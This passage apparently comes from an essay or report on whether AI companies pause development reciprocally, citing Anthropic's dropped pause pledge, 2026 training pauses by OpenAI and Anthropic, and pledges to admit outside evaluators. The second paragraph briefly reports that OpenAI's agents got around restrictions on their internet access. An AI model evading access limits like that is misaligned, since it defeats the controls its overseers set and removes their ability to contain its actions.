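AI companies have also promised to pause, and some have done so. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. The trust threshold would predict the change, because a company with a close competitor has more to lose by stopping alone.

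The American company OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. In September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents had got around restrictions on their internet access. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training in August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each company acted after problems with its own models, so these pauses are weak evidence that one company will stop because another has.

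The evidence of reciprocity is better for a smaller step, admitting outside evaluators. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let them work inside the company. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping its main training runs, and Altman had already said he agreed with Amodei about the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.
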